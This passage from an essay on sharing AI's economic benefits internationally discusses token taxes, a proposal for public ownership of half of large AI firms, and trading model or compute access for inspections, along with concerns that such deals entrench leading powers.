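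Collecting the tax would be difficult. A company could understate its tokens, including the hidden ones a model uses while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the count. If that failed, companies would pay a standard rate, and as a last resort auditors would be given access to the model. They say the first two methods remain unsolved problems. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers might avoid the tax altogether.

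To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to final consumers, not businesses buying AI as an input. An employer that replaced its call centre with AI agents might therefore pay nothing, even though taxing AI is partly meant to make up for lost taxes on wages. Poor countries would also raise little at first. If a country's consumers spent $50 million a year on AI, a 10 percent tax would raise $5 million.

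Powerful countries could try to stop a token tax. In 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Britain kept a similar tax when it made a trade deal with Washington that year, so such pressure does not always work. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries adopt token taxes together, because a large combined market is harder to threaten.

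The United States could also tax tokens and spend the money at home. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal to spend it on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care as automation spreads. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and employers that automate, and notes that existing tax breaks help to pay for the AI boom. A domestic tax could win over American workers but would not help the Kenyan customer's government.

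### Public ownership

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest American AI companies. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026), the companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock into a public fund. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and initially pay out 5 percent a year, or about $1,000 for everyone in the country. An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that hurt the public.

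Existing shareholders would lose half their holdings and have no reason to agree, so the plan depends on Congress passing the law and courts upholding it. Supporters of ordinary taxes think taxes can achieve a similar result. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue that a tax is the best way to secure the public's position as a co-owner of AI.

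Stock is safer than a promise of later payments because the public would own it before any windfall arrived. But Alaska's experience suggests that owning an asset doesn't guarantee payments from it. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The state constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend, and the governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016.

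Owning shares could also make voters less willing to slow AI. If a slowdown cut the dividend by a fifth, each resident would lose $200 a year, and residents would complain to politicians. But residents would also suffer from an AI disaster, so a commission that represented them would have reason to count those losses, which a company answering only to private investors can largely ignore. Whether the commission did count them would depend on who appointed its members. The fund would also leave out foreigners, including the data workers in Nairobi who helped to train the models.

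### Access to models and computing power

Leading states could instead offer partner countries advanced models or computing power in return for accepting inspections and agreeing not to train dangerous systems of their own. This resembles the exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The offer may cost the leaders little, because serving one more customer is cheap compared with training a model. It would also give them fewer competitors to watch.

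The form of access matters more than the amount. A leader can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as the United States briefly did to its allies in June 2026, but it cannot take back a model the partner has downloaded, even if the partner breaks the agreement or criminals misuse it. Chips in the partner's own data centres are a compromise. The partner can use them for several years even if relations break down, but will eventually want replacements, so each side keeps some leverage over the other.

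Access would not satisfy every government. A country that received a free medical model might still object to having no say in how the two leaders developed the next one. Given India's exemption, it would also have reason to ask whether a country that refused the bargain could still get the same models later.

### Would such a bargain entrench the strong?

A deal among those leading in AI could make their advantage permanent. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers might provide some safety by enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves and protect their technological lead. They also argue that safety rules should not stop poorer countries from using AI against poverty. A windfall clause could also let a company keep nine tenths of its unprecedented profits while gaining a reputation for generosity.

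O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that competition, profit and speed push AI development away from safety, and that advanced AI could concentrate power further unless ownership and incentives change. They would treat AI as a commons. On this view, sharing AI profits afterwards leaves the cause of the danger in place and gives more people an interest in preserving it.

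One reply is that the strong may become even stronger without a bargain. Suppose a country with no AI industry expects to gain 5 from a deal that favours the leaders and 8 from open competition, but the chance of disaster is 1 percent under the deal and 10 percent under competition. If the country would lose 100 in a disaster, the deal is worth 4 and competition −2, so it should accept the unfair deal. If it would lose only 20, the deal is worth 4.8 and competition 6, so it should refuse. So governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether such a bargain protects or exploits them.

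Another reply is that weaker parties can limit the privilege if they negotiate while the leaders still need something from them. At the start, they can ask for money, as poorer countries did with the ozone fund, or for chips or shares, and for a vote on how the agreement works. They can insist on an expiry date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave the members without nuclear weapons a chance to demand progress on disarmament before they renewed it. They gave up that chance in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for further promises from the nuclear powers.
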